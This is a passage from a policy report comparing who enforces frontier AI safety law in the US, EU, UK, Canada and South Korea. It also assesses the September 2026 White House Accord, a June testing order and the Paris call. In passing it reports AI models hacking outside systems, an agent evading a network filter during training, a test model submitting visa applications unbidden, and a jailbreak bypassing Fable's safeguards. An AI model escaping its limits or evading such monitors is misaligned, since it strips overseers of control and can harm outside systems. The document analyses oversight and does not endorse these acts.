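| **California's attorney general** | Voters | Voters, or the legislature by impeachment | Legislature and governor | Yes | No minister | Lawsuits are public; no duty to explain a decision not to sue |
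| **South Korea's science ministry** | President | President | Government and parliament | Yes | The minister is in charge | Must give a company reasons for an order |

California's attorney general is the most independent of these enforcers, because the governor cannot fire him. He still needs votes and campaign money, and many attorneys general go on to run for governor. But SB 53 lets him seek only small penalties. The Commission can impose much larger fines, but the AI Office is one of its departments and cannot issue one on its own.

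EU treaties give the Commission some protection by forbidding commissioners from taking instructions from national governments. The greater risk is that commissioners with other priorities will object to a case. In September 2025, according to press reports, the Commission held back a fine against Google over its advertising business because the trade commissioner feared it would disrupt tariff negotiations with the United States. The Commission imposed the fine of almost €3 billion a few days later. A large fine against an American AI developer could meet the same objection.

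The AI Office also promotes the industry. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Office briefed an advisory forum in November on both its enforcement and its innovation work. The newsletter describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups asked EU leaders to follow the Commission's questions to companies with evaluations, market removal and fines where necessary. The groups warned that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check. Without that capacity, even an independent agency would have to take the companies' word.

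In South Korea, one ministry both promotes AI and enforces the AI law. The law took effect in January 2026 and includes safety duties for the most powerful models, but its largest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The ministry announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year. The delay was public and applied to every company, so it differs from dropping a case as a favour, but it still shows how much control a ministry can have over when a law takes practical effect. The minister appointed in 2025, Bae Kyung-hoon, previously ran LG's AI research arm, which develops its own models.

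The British institute and CAISSI cannot punish anyone. Both test models that developers agree to provide, so a company could withdraw its cooperation. A minister who wanted to avoid a confrontation could also stop either institute from publishing a result.

### Canada: a commissioner inside the ministry

In June 2022 the Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger bill. The Act would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems and given all the main enforcement powers to the minister of innovation, science and industry, who was also responsible for promoting the industry. The minister could have ordered an audit, or ordered a company to stop using a system that created a serious risk of imminent harm.

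The bill's AI and Data Commissioner would have been less independent than the title suggested. The minister could have designated a senior official in the department as commissioner, to "assist the Minister" in administering and enforcing the Act. The commissioner would have had only the enforcement powers the minister chose to delegate. The same department ran programmes to develop Canada's AI industry and attract investment.

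Christelle Tessono and colleagues, researchers in Canada and the United States, objected in a 2022 report that the minister would both promote and police AI, and called for independent oversight. By the six tests above, the commissioner would have had almost no independence. The minister would have controlled the commissioner's appointment, funding and power to act, and could have taken back a difficult case.

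The government replied in a companion paper in March 2023 that putting the commissioner's role into law would separate it from the department's other work and let the office build expertise. The government expected to concentrate at first on education and helping companies comply. In late 2023 ministers offered amendments that would have clarified the commissioner's role.

The government's concern about expertise was reasonable, because few people knew how to regulate AI and a new agency would have needed time to recruit them. But the law could have kept the office inside the department while it trained investigators, then made it independent on a fixed date. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, so nobody can tell whether a minister would have interfered.

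### The United States: presidential control

Congress designed the FTC to be harder for a president to control. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the law allowed a president to remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Their terms are longer than a president's four-year term, so a new president would normally have to work with commissioners chosen by the previous president.

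On 18 February 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that brought independent agencies under closer White House supervision. The agencies had to send their significant proposed rules to the White House for review, and their staff had to follow the president's and the US attorney general's interpretations of the law. The budget director gained a role in setting the agencies' performance standards and reviewing their spending. The order exempted the Federal Reserve's decisions on interest rates.

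A month later Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, leaving two Republican commissioners. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities (The National Law Review, *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor*, 2026), but did not accuse them of any of the faults listed in the law. Slaughter sued to get her job back.

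The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Trump, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, and that the FTC exercises that power when it makes rules, investigates companies and sues them. Officials who exercise the president's power must answer to him, Roberts argued, so the president must be able to remove them at will. The Court overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from such removal.

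Roberts also argued that protecting officials from removal by the president does not make them neutral, because they often become more subservient to Congress. In his view, the power to remove officials keeps them accountable to the president and the president accountable to the people. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that Congress may limit the grounds for removing the heads of such commissions. Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026) quotes her warning that the ruling turns the president's duty to carry out the laws into a "license to act in defiance" of them.

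The Court did not define the limits of executive power, and it said that some bodies may fall outside the rule. On the same day, the justices preserved the independence of the Federal Reserve's leadership in *Trump v. Cook* because of its unique role in monetary policy, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence* (2026). An agency that enforces AI safety rules would be much more like the FTC than a central bank.

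Congress therefore probably cannot give a new federal AI regulator the protection from removal that the FTC used to have. It could still require the regulator to publish its reasons, fund it through fees that do not depend on an annual vote, or let states or injured people sue when the regulator does not. The ruling makes preemption matter more, because a federal law that displaced state laws could leave enforcement to officials the president can dismiss.

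A president can now stop an FTC case more easily than he can win one. He can replace a chairman who refuses to drop an investigation, and the evidence may never reach a court. To punish a company, the agency still has to prove a violation, and the company can appeal. But even an investigation based on a weak case can cost a company money and damage its reputation, so courts only partly protect companies from a hostile president.

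### The Super Intelligence Force

Ferguson, the FTC chairman, now has a second role in the White House's AI policy. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs: Ferguson, the defence official Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The Force will send its findings to Trump and his chief of staff.

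The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules. Michael will build a system for developers to report breaches, jailbreaks and other problems early. Clayton will help run a working group on the Accord. The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action. The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

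The Force's members can act through the offices they already hold, but the Force is not a regulator and its warning carried no new penalty. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says the Force is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. Ferguson had already opened the FTC's investigation of several of them.

In The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*, the FTC chair rejects the idea that agents "break loose" with desires of their own and suggests that the developers who instruct them should be liable for harm the agents cause. He thinks the FTC's authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers. If he applied that view to the incidents of 2026, he could bring stronger cases than SB 53's reporting rule allows.

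But the same man is investigating the companies and helping to lead a task force that works with them on a voluntary agreement the president supports. A company could offer more cooperation on the Accord in exchange for an end to the FTC investigation, and the White House might prefer that to a lawsuit. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* describes the FTC after *Slaughter* as being as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is. There is no public evidence of such a bargain. If the FTC closes the investigation, publishing its reasons would make a bargain harder to hide.

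Kupor has said the government will not simply wait for companies to report that they have done their work. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggests that private auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement. The charter, as reported by Hindustan Times, also covers whether developers should have a legal duty to report breaches. A later president could dissolve the Force as easily as Trump created it, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that it lacks a durable strategy backed by Congress.

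### Britain: growth instructions and the call for a regulator

British ministers have put pressure on regulators without changing their formal powers. A law passed in 2015 already required many regulators to consider economic growth. In December 2024 the prime minister, the finance minister and the business secretary wrote to the main regulators asking for ideas to increase growth. The next month ministers replaced Marcus Bokkerink, the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), because they thought the agency was not focused enough on growth. They chose Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, as interim chair.

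In March 2025 the CMA ended a review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI that had begun in 2023. It concluded that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it, so the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation. The timing made critics suspicious, but they can dispute the CMA's published reasons, and nobody has shown that ministers influenced the result.

Ministers can also push a regulator to act. In January 2026, when users of xAI's Grok were making sexualised images of real people, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, publicly pressed the media regulator Ofcom to respond within days. Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. It had contacted the company before she intervened, so the investigation might have begun anyway. Because her pressure was public, people could at least judge it for themselves.

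Britain has no single AI regulator. The CMA, Ofcom, the data-protection authority and others apply their own laws to AI, and none is responsible for checking frontier safety frameworks. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A week earlier, the government had published an update that listed no frontier AI bill.

A single regulator would make it clear who was responsible for a neglected case. It could also concentrate scarce technical staff, though it would know less about medicine or finance than the existing regulators do. It might not be independent. If Parliament gave enforcement powers to the AI Security Institute but kept it inside its current department, a minister responsible for attracting AI companies would also control the agency that punished them, as in the Canadian bill.

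### The ban on Anthropic's models

The clearest case in AI of a minister starting and stopping government action took place under American export law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all use of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers.

*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had told the government about a jailbreak that would bypass Fable's safeguards and give users the abilities of the more dangerous Mythos. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. Two weeks later the Commerce Department allowed selected organisations to use Mythos. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department had worked with the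 company to "analyze and approve" Fable.

The order had more effect than any penalty available under SB 53, because it took two products off the market for more than two weeks. It also led to commitments from Anthropic. According to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026), Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on standards and releases for future models.

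The episode also shows the weakness of leaving the decision to a minister. The government did not publish a test that Fable had failed or a standard it later met, so outsiders cannot tell whether the order was necessary or whether the changes justified lifting it. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI had also delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited the model to approved partners. Sam Altman accepted the case for extensive safety testing but objected to the government "picking the customers". A government that can choose a developer's customers without published criteria could reward a friendly company and punish a critic.

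There is no public case of a minister starting or stopping enforcement of a law that makes developers follow their safety frameworks. These laws are new, so there have been few opportunities. The closest case is the Rytr order, which ended after political instructions, but it concerned fake reviews, and the agency's chairman had disagreed with it before the instructions.

### The case for ministerial control

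Roberts's argument about accountability also has some force outside the United States. Voters can remove a minister who ignores a dangerous model, but not the head of an independent agency. AI can become an election issue. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. But an election is a poor way to correct a single enforcement decision, because voters judge a government on many subjects at once and may never learn that it dropped a case.

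Ministers can also act faster than an independent regulator and call on more agencies. The government stopped the release of Fable without needing a trial, while an agency that had to build a formal case might have taken months. A serious cyberattack by an AI agent could involve intelligence services, the armed forces and a foreign government. An independent regulator could not coordinate them and might not have access to secret evidence.

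Formal independence has not always produced firm regulators. The Financial Services Authority and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission were both more independent of ministers than an ordinary government department, yet the FSA neglected the bank Northern Rock and the NRC hesitated over the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. An AI agency might depend on developers for information and on their former employees for expertise, which could make it less willing than an elected minister to confront the developers.

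These arguments are stronger for emergencies than for deciding whether a company broke a rule last year. A law could let a minister suspend a dangerous model for 30 days, with published reasons and quick court review, and leave penalties for past breaches to an agency that the minister could not direct. The minister could then act fast in an emergency but could not protect a company from penalties. After *Slaughter*, Congress probably cannot fully separate those roles at the federal level, but it could partly separate them by letting elected state attorneys general enforce the federal rule alongside the federal agency.

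## The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which asks AI developers to police themselves in four ways. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The first deadlines fall at the end of December, so there is still time to define what would count as keeping the Accord.

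### The four layers

The commitments fit on one page, most of which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have:

1. internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in training and in use, and ensure that the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
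2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work as intended and gets problems fixed;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls work as intended;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the teams running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

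*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the accord's words about hacking to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. If an agent in a training run gets past a network filter, as one of OpenAI's did that month, the controls should detect it. The internal team should find out why the filter failed and get it repaired, and the auditor should test the repair. The board committee should hear about all of this from someone other than the managers who wanted the run to continue.

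That last step matters because a company can know about a problem and do nothing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI staff saw the danger but could not get executives to act. The Accord gives such staff a route to the board. It calls on companies to "empower" the internal team but does not specify whether the team can stop a training run.

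### What the text leaves open

The clause about hacking comes closest to being checkable by an outsider, because a model that breaks into another company's systems has plainly failed it. The rest has no test procedure or pass mark, so it isn't a fixed, testable standard. An auditor has to assess whether controls work "as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A monitor designed to catch half of all escape attempts would be working as intended if it caught half.

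Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common or government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and will presumably pay it. The accord's text describes the auditor as independent but does not define the term. Illinois's audit law is much more specific about independence and payment.

The Accord does not require a company to publish its auditor's findings, which may be its most damaging gap. Customers can punish a careless company, as in the release race described earlier, only if they see the results. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had influence without publishing its findings because an insurer and a federal regulator could act on them. The Accord assigns nobody outside the company to act on an auditor's findings.

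The text also attaches no consequence to a failed audit. The board committee should ensure that the company fixes the problem, but the text sets no deadline and does not require the company to keep the model out of use in the meantime. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat a broken promise as deception. It would have an easy case against a company that falsely claimed to have an auditor, but a company with poor controls could dispute the meaning of "robust".

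### The dates set in December

On 3 December members of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, met representatives of the signatories to set dates. SpaceX took part in place of xAI, which it owns. The White House's statement, as quoted by CNA, uses stronger wording for some steps than for others.

| Date | Step | Commitment or aim | Public evidence that the company did it |
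|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team | Commitment (the companies "agreed") | The name of its head, its powers, and whom it reports to |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Commitment ("agreed") | The auditor's name, the date and scope of the contract, and the terms of payment |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | Commitment, but only to announce the process | A published description with dates for each control |
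| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Commitment ("committed") | The text of the standards, or the auditor's confirmation that they are in force |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | Aim ("will aim") | The date of the meeting, the members' names and their conclusions |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. It does, because companies now have deadlines they can miss. But a company whose board committee has not met by the end of January will not have broken its promise, because it promised only to try.

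The steps also come in an awkward order. The companies must hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards, so an auditor may start work without definite standards to audit against. Starting early could let the auditor help improve the standards, but it would then be checking rules it had helped write. The board committees may also meet before any auditor has reported, and would then depend largely on management's account.

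Some companies could meet the December deadlines by renaming existing arrangements. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that many developers already have internal safety teams. Anthropic and OpenAI also use outside evaluators, so either company announcing that it had met the deadline would be weak evidence that the Accord had changed anything. A named auditor with real access would be stronger evidence at xAI, which got an F in the AI Safety Index. The best evidence for any of them would be a change the company did not want to make, such as delaying a release after an auditor's finding.

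Most of the evidence in the table will exist only if a company volunteers it. Several of the companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Alphabet, are publicly traded. If they describe their auditors or board committees in filings to investors, those statements will be more credible than the same statements in a blog post, because lying in a filing carries legal risk.

### The defence and the criticism

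Trump described the Accord as "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

The best argument for the Accord is its speed. The companies signed it about 11 weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. On the day they signed, a single objection in the Senate blocked a bill that would have required reviews of advanced models. If the signatories meet the December deadline, they will have auditors a year before Illinois's audit duty begins. They can also change their methods without waiting for a legislature, which is useful when an evaluation can go out of date within months.

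This flexibility appeals to people who distrust regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls the Accord a positive step in many ways and a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The Accord might also become the basis of a law. Its text says that codifying the four layers may make sense "over time", and Crowell & Moring find many of the same principles in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress. Legislators similarly built SB 53 on voluntary frameworks. But in the model by Maxwell and colleagues described earlier, companies volunteer just enough to make a campaign for legislation not worth the cost. Sacks's reaction fits that model, while Amodei's fits the more hopeful view that the Accord could lead to legislation.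 The signatories' statements about the FRONTIER Act will be better evidence than either man's remarks.

Critics can object that the accord has no penalty, that its controls are vague, and that some major companies did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Only six of the 12 developers that have published a safety framework are signatories. The objection about missing signatories is weaker for the most capable American models, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed. It is stronger for open-weight models, because neither Mistral nor any Chinese developer signed.

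The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which might remedy the vagueness. Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Having a public agency set the standards would avoid some of that risk. California has enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, which may eventually let outsiders judge whether a signatory chose a competent one.

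### The June order on testing before release

The White House had tried a different voluntary scheme in June. Executive Order 14409 required a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the order does not require the group to disclose how it assesses a model. The White House finished the framework in August and kept it secret.

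The scheme was less voluntary than it sounded. Soon after Trump signed the order, the government imposed the export ban described earlier on Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House official who says the views are not OpenAI's, argues that the order had in practice created a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the government. It predicted that officials would refuse every request for a general release until they had a safety standard, but the government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models within weeks without publishing one. Developers still could not look up the requirements for their next models.

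De Mooy accepts that the government has good reason to review models with advanced cyber abilities before release, but she objects to leaving the process to officials' discretion. Export rules offer an alternative. For decades the government has published the thresholds for these rules, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a processor, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A similar public threshold for AI would at least tell developers when to expect a review. In the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño*, the analyst who gave the Accord qualified support objects that the White House never explained what the testing framework was for. Libertarians and advocates of stronger oversight therefore have a similar complaint about the Accord.

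### The Paris call

The third voluntary scheme came from President Macron of France. Press reports disagree about who signed the Paris call for AI safety and security on 9 November. BetaKit, a Canadian technology site, listed Canada and five other countries and counted ten companies. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) counted seven companies. The official text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine of each:

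- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

The call remains open to new signatories, so reporters may have counted at different times. Neither the American nor the Chinese government was on the official list.

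The Paris call goes further than the Accord on disclosure. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Developers also promised to disclose their models' known risks and to have a way of shutting down any model they control, even during training or internal use. California's SB 1047 would have made a similar shutdown capability a legal requirement. An inspector could test the shutdown promise by ordering a shutdown and timing it, but the call sets no time limit.

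Other passages are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing information about control incidents and early signs of serious harm, which would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But they have agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. They also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. In Britain and Canada, which have no frontier AI regulator, this commits them to little for now.

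The French safety group CeSIA thinks the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he didn't object to anything in the statement, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

| | White House Accord | June executive order | Paris call |
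|---|---|---|---|
| **Main step** | Four layers of controls and checks inside each company | Government access for up to 30 days before release | Shared evaluation methods, incident reporting and shutdown mechanisms |
| **Standard that outsiders can read** | None yet; companies need not publish their minimum standards | None; the framework is secret | None yet; signatories plan common technical standards |
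| **Publication of results** | Not required | Not required | Non-sensitive findings, in a standard format |
| **Deadlines for companies** | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None public | None |
| **Consequence of failure** | None stated | None public, though the government used export law against Anthropic | None stated |

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the Accord and the Paris call. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have not signed the promise to publish evaluation findings, and Microsoft has not signed the promise to hire an auditor.
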